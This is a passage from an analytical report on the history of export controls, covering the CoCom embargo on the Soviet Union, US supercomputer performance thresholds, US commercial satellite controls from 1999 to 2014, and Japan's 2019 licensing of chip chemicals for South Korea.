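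Both Pentagon estimates came from people with a stake in the policy. Mountain was crediting controls that he administered, and the Defense Department was arguing for stricter ones, so a dramatic fall in the lead helped its case. The department offered no calculation to support the figures. Its evidence on acquisitions is firmer because it drew on Soviet records, though it warned that Soviet managers generally exaggerated their savings from foreign technology.

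Even if the lead did shrink by about six years, that does not measure the embargo's effect. The department attributed the fall largely to equipment Soviet buyers had obtained, much of it illegally. Without an embargo, they could have bought more machines openly, along with maintenance and training, and might have closed the gap faster. Only Mountain tried to connect the controls to a number of years, and he said only that they contributed to the lead. Despite the smuggling, the Pentagon still saw a sizable American lead in microelectronics and high-speed data processing in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

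### Was the Soviet economy the real obstacle?

Lind and Mastanduno doubt that the embargo was the main reason for the lead. They think the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it needed, but its industry could not spread that technology between factories, improve it or turn it into commercial products. They rely partly on Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet imports of technology, and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry.

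Soviet managers had to meet production quotas. A manager who stopped a line to install a new process risked missing his quota and gained little if the process worked. Factories in different industries had few direct links, so a plant could not easily find a supplier for an unfamiliar part. Miller argues that copying made matters worse, because the technology had advanced by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line.

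The chemical industry offers a rough test of whether the embargo was the main problem, because Western companies did supply it with a good deal of equipment. If the embargo had been the main problem, Soviet chemical plants should have learned from these imports and become self-sufficient, but Hanson found that they kept depending on Western suppliers. One group of managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told the operator to use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise.

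This is good evidence that an open market would not have brought Soviet industry level with the West, but weaker evidence that the embargo made no difference. Hanson himself concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, because it helped to delay progress. The arms industry was also better at absorbing technology than the civilian economy, since it had priority for money, equipment and the best engineers. The Department of Defense came to think that it had underestimated the Soviet ability to assimilate Western technology. According to the department, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting from Western documents or hardware by the early 1980s. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter, for example, saved Soviet designers an estimated five years.

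The embargo and the inefficiency may have reinforced each other. Bucy's task force found that technology passes most effectively when a seller teaches the buyer over several years. Soviet chipmakers needed that kind of help more than most, and smugglers could provide little of it. The department listed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West as the reasons Soviet industry would keep depending on foreign innovation. Such a country is more vulnerable to an embargo than one that innovates well. The Soviet case is therefore a poor guide to how a similar embargo would affect China, whose companies absorb foreign technology far more readily.

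### Allies, customers and the Toshiba affair

The worst dispute among the allies followed the pipeline sanctions of 1982, which had brought Dresser France to a halt. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts. A similar difference of interests weakened the embargo itself, because American companies lost business to European and Japanese competitors whenever Washington enforced the rules more strictly than its partners did.

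The Japanese company Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms firm, then supplied computer-controlled machines that ended up making submarine propellers at a Leningrad shipyard. In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track.

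The Soviet Union had Western help with this problem besides the machines. The Department of Defense had already listed an acoustic analyser that Soviet military intelligence obtained for quieting submarines. But the affair shows how an embargo can break down when each supplier expects its competitors to sell anyway. The French government defended its companies' sales by saying the machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". Because CoCom had no treaty, the other members had to rely on French and Japanese authorities to enforce the rules.

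The National Academies' committee concluded in 1987 that the United States was losing jobs and money because of export controls, and that customers in friendly countries were looking for other suppliers of the controlled goods. Licensing delays were one reason, but the committee thought the more important one was that customers no longer considered the United States a reliable supplier, an impression the pipeline dispute had strengthened. These losses are difficult to estimate because one has to assume which orders American firms would have won without the controls, and because a customer who has redesigned a product around a Japanese part may not return when the rules change.

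The committee also cited Defense Department studies of how much the controls saved. These studies estimated that if the Soviet military could obtain everything the controls denied it, it would save $500 million to $1 billion a year, and the United States would have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. At both ends of the range, each dollar the Soviet Union saved would cost the United States $14.60. The estimate of U.S. savings depends almost entirely on this ratio and assumes that the United States would choose to match each Soviet gain.

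### Do targeted controls always grow?

Lind and Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, argue from this history that controls meant to be narrow expand over time and become weaker as they grow. Officials keep finding civilian technologies that help the rival's armed forces. Presidents use export controls to punish the rival's behaviour, as Carter and Reagan did over the trial of a Soviet dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. Politicians also attack any sale that later proves embarrassing, which makes officials cautious about approving later ones.

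A longer list means more licences to process and more lost trade for the allies, who become less willing to enforce it. Lind and Mastanduno see the same process in American controls on China. A former Biden administration official told them that he fought every day to limit the size of the "yard" of controlled technologies.

CoCom's record fits this account only in part. The lists became shorter after the Korean War and stayed fairly narrow through the 1960s, and governments made many exceptions in the 1970s. So the lists grew when tension rose and shrank when it eased or when the allies insisted. American policy on China has also moved in both directions. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of an Nvidia chip and of chip design software, then allowed them again within months as part of a trade deal.

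The strongest reply to their argument is that a list that never grows soon stops working. Before 1980 the Soviet Union could legally buy hundreds of tons of the purified silicon used to make chips, because CoCom did not restrict it. Once the West did restrict it, Soviet buyers had to use smugglers. Adding silicon to the list closed an obvious gap in the embargo on chips, which is different from continuing to control personal computers that shops all over the world sold. Bucy's task force had a similar distinction in mind when it proposed controlling more know-how and far fewer products.

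Some evidence also suggests that a leaky embargo can still block much of what its target seeks. In the early 1980s the Military Industrial Commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year for Western hardware and documents, and its collectors fulfilled about a third of them. The Department of Defense took this as a strong sign that export controls, along with counterintelligence and company security, were having an effect. But the other two-thirds stayed on the commission's list, so some were delayed rather than denied. The number of requests fully met was also rising, from about 3,500 in the five years to 1980 to an expected 5,000 or more in the next five.

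Figures from the National Academies give Lind and Mastanduno some support here. By Soviet estimates, about 70 percent of the items acquired in the West were under export control, and this share hardly changed between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, when the rules were stricter. If the stricter rules had stopped many controlled items from getting through, the share should have fallen, unless the rules had also brought more goods under control. But the figure covers only what Soviet collectors obtained, so it cannot show how often they failed.

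The argument is strongest on cooperation among the allies. CoCom's members faced a common military threat and did at most 10 percent of their trade with the Warsaw Pact, yet they still quarrelled over which goods to restrict. They dissolved the committee in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, and lets each government decide what to export.

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, have proposed a new multilateral body, "CoCom's daughter", aimed at China and Russia. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it, because most advanced economies now depend heavily on trade with China and a formal regime would force them to take sides. South Korea, for example, might refuse to join. But Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge that bargaining with one government at a time let Chinese companies stockpile lithography machines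 and other equipment after Washington announced its chip controls and before its partners brought in their own rules.

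## US performance thresholds for exported computers, to 2006

CoCom's lists covered many kinds of goods, but for the most powerful computers the United States came to rely on a single speed threshold. In 1984 it agreed to coordinate exports with Japan, whose firms had begun to compete with American supercomputer makers. At first the two governments controlled about ten computers by name and added any new model that could perform more than 100 million calculations a second. In 1991 they replaced the list of names with a speed threshold. Any faster machine counted as a supercomputer, and companies could export it to most countries only under strict conditions.

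Buyers might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who could use the computer, or software that recorded what it was doing. Officials generally refused sales to countries such as Iran. These rules were a targeted control on one product and are the closest precedent for today's limits on AI chips.

### How the thresholds worked

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure that CoCom adopted in 1990. They calculated the rating from the hardware alone, mainly from how fast each processor ran and the length of the numbers it handled, so they could rate any design quickly without running a program on it. In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) thought the measure worked about as well as any single number could. But two computers with the same rating could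 differ greatly in usefulness, because the rating ignored memory size and took little account of how quickly processors exchanged data.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided other countries into four tiers, which the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described in *Export Controls* (1998). Exporters needed no licence for the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan. They needed one to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to the second tier, which included countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and eastern Europe. In the third tier, 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, they needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and above 2,000 for military buyers and any buyer suspected of helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. The administration in effect banned sales to the fourth tier, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya.

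The table compares the thresholds with the speed of widely sold computers. Up to 1994 the threshold is the official definition of a supercomputer, and from 1996 it is the level at which a sale to a third-tier country needed a licence. The figures come from Goodman and colleagues, two rules of the Commerce Department's export bureau, *Computers* (1994) and *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), and two GAO reports, *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002).

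| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | Widely sold computers at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | By early 1993, Silicon Graphics was building workstations above this level |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | By mid-1995, servers with many processors reached about 4,200 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Forecast for the same kind of server: 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997 |
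| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Expected for early 2001: eight-processor computers of 26,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | No comparable estimate |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in under 11 years, doubling about every 13 months. It rose because chips were getting faster and manufacturers were putting more processors in each machine. Goodman and colleagues found that the speed of multiprocessor workstations and servers had grown a hundredfold in three years.

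Export controls cost American companies the most when the performance threshold lagged behind advances in computing. In the early 1990s the government treated workstation makers as supercomputer companies, which brought them licensing and security costs. The controls cost much less at the top of the market because few of these machines were sold. By 1995 manufacturers had sold only several tens of machines rated at about 7,000 MTOPS worldwide.

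### Three conditions for a workable threshold

Goodman and colleagues argued that limiting the speed of exported computers makes sense only under three conditions. First, some problems of great importance to national security must be impossible to solve, or to solve well, without a very fast computer. Second, some hostile or worrying countries must have the scientists and armed forces to use the answers. Third, the computers must have features that let governments control them. The policy has no purpose unless the first two conditions hold, and it cannot work without the third.

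They thought all three conditions held during the Cold War, and they knew of few cases in which an adversary had secretly obtained a Western supercomputer. To test the conditions in 1995, they estimated two speeds. The lower was the speed of the fastest computer that governments could no longer keep track of, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The upper was the lowest speed above that level that important military work required. They found one group of such uses at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. A sensible threshold would lie between the two speeds, so the government could choose anything from roughly 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS.

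The gap between those numbers was small, and ordinary computers were quickly closing it. If the lower number rose above the speed needed for every important military task, no threshold would satisfy the conditions.

### Ordinary chips, linked machines and foreign suppliers

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled the export of nearly every computer going to a communist country. It lifted controls on the first personal computers in 1985, because factories around the world were making them by the million. By 1995 much faster machines also relied on mass-produced parts. Supercomputer makers had once designed their own processors, but nearly all large parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, now used chips developed for workstations. Only a mass market could recover the billions of dollars it cost to develop and manufacture these chips.

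These machines were also easy to enlarge. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a server with two processors for $128,000 and one with 18 for $1.2 million. A customer could buy a small model below the threshold and add processors later without the manufacturer knowing. Dealers handled many of the sales, and used machines soon came on the market. Goodman and colleagues therefore assumed that governments lost control of a model about two years after its launch.

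GAO objected in 1998 that the study had not shown this. The study never calculated what it would cost to track the machines, and its estimates of how many a company could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. GAO also asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had upgraded an American computer in breach of the rules, and received none. The lack of cases is weak evidence that no such upgrades happened, since the concern was that nobody would notice them.

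Buyers could also link computers that were each slow enough to export freely into a cluster that was faster than the threshold. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues gave clusters little weight, because communication between the machines was 10 to 100 times worse than inside a large computer. Clusters did well on jobs that split into independent parts, such as analysing many images, but poorly on weather forecasting, where the parts depend on one another.

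Five years later GAO considered the whole system ineffective, mainly because of clusters of linked computers. A Commerce Department advisory committee had reported in 1999 that clusters built from readily available parts were reaching up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of August 2000. The software was free or cheap, and university computer science departments taught the methods. GAO warned against simply adding up the ratings of linked machines, so the 70,000 figure probably overstates what a cluster could do on harder problems. Clusters of ready-made parts performed at best about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. They also took a lot of work to run, though this mattered less in countries such as China and India, where skilled labour was cheap.

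Foreign suppliers weakened the controls less than American officials had feared. In 1998 GAO found three Japanese companies that competed with American ones worldwide, plus a German and a British firm that sold mainly within Europe. All three countries had controls similar to those of the United States. GAO concluded that third-tier countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. The agreement with Japan had closed off the most obvious alternative source, but it could not stop customers from building a fast computer by combining permitted ones.

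### India's PARAM

India built its own supercomputer from parts the export controls did not cover. According to Goodman and colleagues, its weather bureau installed an American Cray X-MP supercomputer in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. In 1987 the United States refused to sell India a more powerful Cray. The Indian government then founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build an alternative, and C-DAC completed its first supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

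Indian work on parallel computers began before the refusal. A laboratory in Bangalore built a small one with four Intel processors in 1986. But Goodman and colleagues thought the price of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them persuaded Indian engineers to develop their own. The engineers used transputers, British processors with built-in links that made it easy to connect many of them.

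C-DAC's next model, the PARAM 8600 of 1992, added Intel's i860 chip. With 64 processors it had a theoretical peak of 1.5 billion calculations a second. That was about nine times the peak of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, and close to the rating of a single processor in a Cray C90, which could have 16. MTOPS ratings are roughly comparable with these figures, so on paper India could build a machine rated at nearly eight times the American threshold of the time. By 1995 customers in India and five other countries, including Russia, had installed more than 30 PARAM systems.

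Peak speed overstates the practical performance of parallel computers like C-DAC's. A Cray was easier to program and performed well on a wider range of problems. C-DAC employed more than a hundred software developers, and adapting programs to the parallel design was still one of its main concerns in 1995. India also had no factories able to make advanced processors, so it depended on foreign chips. American and European chipmakers gave their established customers the technical details of new processors first, which left engineers elsewhere months or years behind. By the mid-1990s, ordinary Western servers had overtaken most computers designed in India, Russia and China. GAO reported in 1998 that all three countries' machines were believed to have limited capabilities.

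The refusal therefore delayed India and cost it money, though nobody can say how long or how much, and led it to build a computer that no foreign government could supervise. India could do this because the US threshold covered finished computers but not their processors, which were sold openly. The limits on total processing performance (TPP) that the United States has set since 2022 apply to the chips themselves.

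### How the rules of the 1990s measured up

The first condition, that important military work needs fast computers, was only partly met. Goodman and colleagues asked engineers to name the slowest computer they could use for a particular job. About two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes they examined could run, at some level of adequacy, on clusters or networks of computers that governments could not control. The speed needed for a given job also tends to fall as programmers find better methods. But developing acoustic sensors and processing some radar images required at least 7,000 MTOPS, and military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts required 10,000 or more.

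Nobody properly tested the second condition, which concerns what other countries could do with the machines. The 1995 study was meant to assess this but lacked the data. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, asked the government's security agencies for it again and received few answers.

The main exception was nuclear weapons. A Department of Energy study that GAO summarised in 1998 found that fast computers would help China's programme most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. It also found that India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because their tests that May had given them data to work with. Goodman and colleagues had concluded that nuclear weapons could no longer justify the controls. That is compatible with the study's findings, because computers of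 that speed would help a weapons designer but were too common by 1998 to withhold.

On the third condition, the government's limits were inconsistent. The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers was below the speed judged controllable in the 1995 study, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. It also worked only if exporters knew which customers were military. After the 1996 change, companies sent computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. By then, Congress had required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling anything above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. American officials also had to inspect the computers after delivery, but an inspection could confirm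 only where a machine was, and China had refused some inspections.

The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was easier to defend in 1996, but the study had predicted that widely sold servers would pass it in 1997 and recommended a review at least every 12 months. The administration left the limit unchanged until 1999. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested tying them to a performance index.

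From 2000 the government came close to doing this. That August it set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS, just above the 26,000 it expected eight-processor computers to reach a few months later. Exporters no longer needed licences for machines that anyone could buy, but the threshold now followed the market and had little to do with military need. The president's report justifying the increase discussed 22 military uses, whereas the 1998 study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to that speed. In *Export Controls* (2001), GAO made much the same criticism of the next increase.

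Goodman, Wolcott and Homer still considered the controls viable in 1998, though much weaker than before. They found it increasingly hard to identify any use of computers that strongly met all three conditions.

### The new formula of 2006

By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS no longer measured computer performance properly. The Commerce Department's advisers considered counting processors or using a standard speed test instead, but neither would have dealt with clusters. Other experts proposed attaching monitoring devices to exported computers. The devices would have needed the buyer's cooperation and could not have shown what the computer was used for.

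A Defense Department official suggested concentrating controls on traditional supercomputers with specialised processors, like those made by Cray and the Japanese firms NEC and Fujitsu. These could solve military problems that could not be divided among the computers in a cluster, and industry experts estimated the total market at about 300 machines a year. They met the third condition far better than servers, which dealers sold in the thousands.

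The formula that replaced MTOPS followed similar reasoning. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on it in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts trillions of floating-point operations (calculations with numbers that can have fractional parts) a second and weights them by type of processor. According to GAO, vector processors, which apply one operation to a whole row of numbers and which Cray had long used, count for more. A specialised supercomputer would therefore reach the threshold at a lower raw speed than a computer built from ordinary chips. The president's report to Congress presented this as a better way to separate special-order machines from commercial ones. The formula did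 not stop buyers from linking computers that each fell below the new limit.

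## US controls on commercial satellites, 1999–2014

While the United States was raising its limits on computers, it tightened its controls on satellites. In 1996 the government had moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons, to the Commerce Department's more lenient list of dual-use goods. In 1999, on orders from Congress, it moved them back, along with nearly all their parts.

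### From a failed launch to the munitions list

In 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708. A committee of engineers from two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, reviewed the Chinese investigation of the failure. The committee disagreed with the findings, pointed to two other possible causes and recommended more tests. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the Defense Department concluded that this advice had very likely led China to the true cause. Rockets that launch satellites share much of their technology with long-range missiles, and a congressional inquiry led by Representative Christopher Cox treated the affair as a leak of missile design information.

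Existing rules required a State Department licence to advise a foreign rocket maker, even while the satellites themselves were on the Commerce list, and neither company had obtained one. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) adds that no government monitors were present, because the launches took place under Commerce rules. Congress dealt with this gap in October 1998 by requiring monitors at launches in most countries outside NATO. The same law also reclassified the hardware, although the leak had not come from it.

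The United States was the only country with a space industry that treated all commercial satellites as munitions. Its munitions list included any part that a manufacturer had modified to fit a satellite, even parts with no military function, such as the mechanism that unfolds an antenna. Companies needed State Department approval to hold technical discussions with a foreign customer or take part in a bid. A European company that put a single American part in its satellite needed US permission to sell the satellite to another country. Satellites were the only dual-use goods that the president could not remove from the munitions list when they became common.

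The controls were therefore sector-wide, but they did not ban exports worldwide. Most customers faced a delay and a risk of refusal. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions, and only 0.3 percent were denied or returned to the applicant for lack of information.

### American market share before and after

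The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* says the reclassification encouraged foreign rivals to take business from American manufacturers. The main evidence comes from the 2007 assessment, for which the Commerce Department surveyed 274 companies and business units and received 202 replies. The Air Force Research Laboratory combined the replies with industry and launch records and calculated the American share of the world market in three ways.

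| What the share measures | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The American share fell on every measure, but by very different amounts. In the late 1990s American manufacturers built large fleets of small, low-orbit satellites for companies such as Iridium and Globalstar. Once those fleets were in place, the American share would have dropped under any export rules. The American share of geosynchronous satellites, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation and are much larger and more expensive, is a better measure of how competitive the manufacturers were. It fell by 10 percentage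 points.

Some of this decline probably began before the controls could have caused it. A satellite takes several years to go from order to launch, so customers had ordered many of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 before the rules changed. Yet six of the ten points of decline had already occurred by then. The period before the change also includes 1994 and 1995, when American companies dominated the market even though the State Department was still in charge of satellite exports.

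The telecoms slump that began around 2000 is a less convincing explanation for the falling American share. Operators ordered fewer satellites, but a slump reduces every manufacturer's sales and does not necessarily change their market shares. World revenue from satellite manufacturing averaged about $10 billion a year in all three periods, while American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. These figures include government satellites, so they may hide a deeper fall in commercial orders. The slump could also have hurt American firms more than others, since they had built most of the low-orbit fleets.

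The effect of European competition is harder to separate from that of the controls. European governments invested directly in the commercial side of their satellite industry. Between 2002 and 2006 European manufacturers introduced three new satellite platforms, the basic models adapted for each customer, while American manufacturers had introduced none since 1999. American rocket companies' share of the international commercial launch market also fell from 40 to 20 percent, which the Air Force Research Laboratory attributed mainly to price and to the end of the low-orbit fleets. American satellite makers would probably have lost some market share in these years even if the law had not changed.

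### Lost sales and the burden on small suppliers

Companies in the survey also reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of munitions licensing between 2003 and 2006, or $588 million a year. The lost sales equaled about 17 percent of the $13.6 billion that the companies did sell abroad, but only about 1 percent of the American space industry's revenue, because the industry sold more than 90 percent of its products and services at home.

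The companies mostly blamed the losses on delays rather than refusals. The State Department denied only about 1 percent of applications, but the average time to approve a technical assistance agreement, which companies needed before they could start talking to a customer, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The loss figures are the companies' own estimates, and companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to estimate high. But the total leaves out customers who never approached an American supplier.

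Complying with the rules cost the industry an average of $49 million a year, and small suppliers paid the most relative to their exports. Prime contractors, which sell complete satellites, launches or services, spent about 1 percent of their foreign sales on compliance. Makers of major components spent 2 to 3 percent, and suppliers of simpler parts and materials 6 to 8 percent. About one company in six had decided not to apply for licences in future. A working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also found that smaller suppliers had suffered most, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008).

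However, the industry as a whole was doing well. Between 2003 and 2006, the surveyed companies' total space sales rose by 44 percent and their employment by 22 percent, and none reported layoffs because of export controls. Growth in government contracts and satellite services at home outweighed the lost exports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) covered 2009 to 2012. Of the 3,780 organisations surveyed, 995 used the export control system for space products or services, and 35 percent of those had lost sales because of it. Their losses came to between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. This is less than in the earlier survey, but the two are not directly comparable, because the later one covered many more organisations and asked them to choose from ranges. Some of the lost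 trade may not have needed a licence. One large company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not work out whether the rules applied.

The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that supported reform, gave a much higher estimate of $21 billion in satellite revenue lost from 1999 to 2009, according to Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the annual loss in the 2007 survey. The whole fall in the American share of manufacturing revenue was also worth about $2 billion a year by 2002–2006, so blaming the controls for all of it would give a similar figure. Because that fall had other causes too, $21 billion is probably too high.

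### Satellites without American parts

European manufacturers could avoid the re-export rule by leaving out American parts. They advertised the resulting products as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the munitions list. In one case, engineers redesigned the SED-26 star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, to replace its American components with French ones. In the 2007 survey, American companies said that the European Space Agency had directed European firms to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid for the development of competing products. More than a third of the companies said that ITAR-free products had affected them.

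Companies in the later survey said the practice had spread to Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel by 2012. One company described itself as "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. In the same survey, 128 organisations said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. Some of these competitors started by making substitutes for American parts and later sold them in the United States as well. Critics of the chip controls now make a similar claim about foreign manufacturers.

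This evidence comes almost entirely from American companies describing their rivals, and the rivals had motives besides the controls. In the 2007 survey, the reason companies most often added to those already listed was a European preference for buying European. But the re-export rule gave even customers without that preference a reason to avoid American parts, and some were willing to pay more to do so. The control therefore increased foreign availability. The Departments of Defense and State acknowledged in 2012 that strict controls would not stop other countries from developing satellites. They added that a country that stops buying American parts is harder to monitor, because its licence applications no longer show what it is building.

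Not all European satellites were designed without American parts. Shortly before 2012, China tried to buy a complete, working constellation of European imaging satellites, but the re-export rule blocked the sale because the satellites contained American technology.

### What China lost

Sanctions that Congress imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 already barred Chinese rockets from launching American satellites unless the president granted a waiver. The sanctions also banned munitions exports to China. Once the United States classified satellite parts as munitions, that ban extended to foreign satellites containing them. Chinese rockets launched two American satellites in December 1998 and two more in June 1999. The US government had approved all four under the old rules. By 2012 no president had granted a waiver for a satellite licensed as a munition.

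China thus could no longer launch most of the world's commercial satellites. Nobody can say how many launches it lost, because that depends on how many operators would have chosen a Chinese rocket. In 2010 all 15 of China's launches were for its own programmes. One American company reported that a foreign manufacturer had developed an ITAR-free version of its satellite platform so that customers could use the Long March, which suggests that some customers wanted to.

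China's space programme nevertheless grew quickly. In 2010 it made 15 launches, a national record and one more than the United States. The payloads included five navigation satellites, nine remote sensing satellites and a second lunar mission. China had also begun selling complete satellites to countries in South America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Government programmes gave Chinese rocket engineers regular work, so losing foreign customers probably hurt China's export income more than its engineers' skills.

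The Defense and State departments, however, argued that China had made this progress partly by copying foreign designs and acquiring controlled goods illegally, so it would have advanced even faster if it could have bought American technology openly. This is plausible, but they didn't estimate how much faster. The blocked constellation is the clearest example of something China went without. Without it, China could still buy high-resolution images from European, Canadian and Indian suppliers and from two American ones, GeoEye and DigitalGlobe, but it could not control the satellites that took them.

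The measures against leaks of know-how have a better record. From October 1999 to December 2009, the Defense Department monitored more than 100 foreign launches of American satellites and learned of no unauthorised transfers. None of these launches were in China, so this shows only that monitoring could work elsewhere. But monitoring responded directly to what had gone wrong in 1996, and it did not depend on treating antenna mechanisms as weapons. The monitoring requirements still followed the wording of the law more closely than the risk of a leak. In Russia, monitors had to watch a special table for holding the satellite even after the satellite had left it, yet no monitor had to attend when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for an American rocket.

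### The return to dual-use licensing

In April 2012 the two departments recommended that Congress again let the president decide how to classify satellites. They judged that ordinary communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites were neither unique to American military industry nor critical to national security. In May, as The Space Review reported, the House of Representatives passed a defence bill containing the change, though some in the industry doubted it would become law. Congress approved the final version that December. The Commerce and State departments published the new rules in May 2014, and most took effect in November.

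The new rules largely followed the departments' plan. Most communications satellites, the less powerful imaging satellites and most of their parts moved to the Commerce list. Military and intelligence satellites stayed on the munitions list, along with imaging satellites above certain technical thresholds. Help with foreign launches and failure investigations, the kind of service that had caused the trouble in 1996, also stayed on the munitions list. American companies could send many items to 36 friendly countries without an individual licence. A foreign manufacturer could usually resell a satellite without American permission if controlled American parts made up no more than 25 percent of its value.

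The law kept a ban on exports to China and launches there, and the 25 percent allowance did not apply to China. A European satellite with a single specially designed American connector still needed a US licence to go there, and officials would normally refuse it. This exception is hard to reconcile with the departments' argument that strict controls achieve nothing when equivalent goods are available elsewhere, since China could buy those goods too. The departments justified it by the close ties between China's civilian and military space industries, which made it likely that the armed forces would get whatever the civilian side bought. Because of the exception, manufacturers who hoped to sell satellites to China, or launch them there, still had a reason to avoid American parts.

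## Japan's licensing of three chip chemicals for South Korea, 2019–2023

Japan's restriction of July 2019 covered only three chemicals going to South Korea, whereas the American satellite rules covered almost everything that industry sold abroad. On 1 July the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that from 4 July, Japanese companies would need an individual licence to send hydrogen fluoride, photoresists or fluorinated polyimides to South Korea. Until then they could use bulk licences, each of which allows many shipments.

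The two governments disagreed about the reason for the licensing. In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during the Second World War. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled these claims. According to Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, METI presented the new licensing as proper export control, citing "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the chemicals, which have military uses. But the ministry also complained of damaged "relations of trust" between the two countries, the news agency BSS reported. South Korea saw the measure as coercion over the court rulings. *Securitizing high-technology industries* likewise describes it as an attempt to show Japan's influence over Korean industry.

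### The chemicals and the licences

Chip factories use hydrogen fluoride to clean silicon wafers and etch unwanted material off them. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Fluorinated polyimides are heat-resistant plastics that can replace glass in flexible displays, so a shortage would have hurt screen makers more than chipmakers.

Goodman, Kim and VerWey, staff of the US International Trade Commission, calculated in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (2019) that each month South Korea bought about $34 million of these materials from Japan and exported $8.4 billion of chips and display parts that depended on them, or about $250 for every dollar of chemicals. Licensing such materials, as China later did with minerals, is attractive because it lets a state threaten a large industry while risking little of its own trade.

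The Korea International Trade Association estimated that in the first five months of 2019, Japan supplied 44 percent of South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride, 92 percent of its photoresist and 94 percent of its fluorinated polyimide. The polyimide figure is unreliable because the customs categories also include many unrestricted plastics. Studies using other categories put Japan's share of polyimide imports at 21 or 45 percent.

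The licences covered only part of this trade. According to *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft* (2019) by CISTEC, a Japanese non-profit that specialises in export controls, they applied to nearly all the high-purity hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers use, but only to a small part of the polyimide films and to photoresists for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV resists made up less than 1 percent of their customs category by quantity. CISTEC had the backing of Japanese industry associations and was arguing against Korean retaliation. It pointed out that exporters already needed individual licences to send hydrogen fluoride to Taiwan and China, and said those sales went smoothly.

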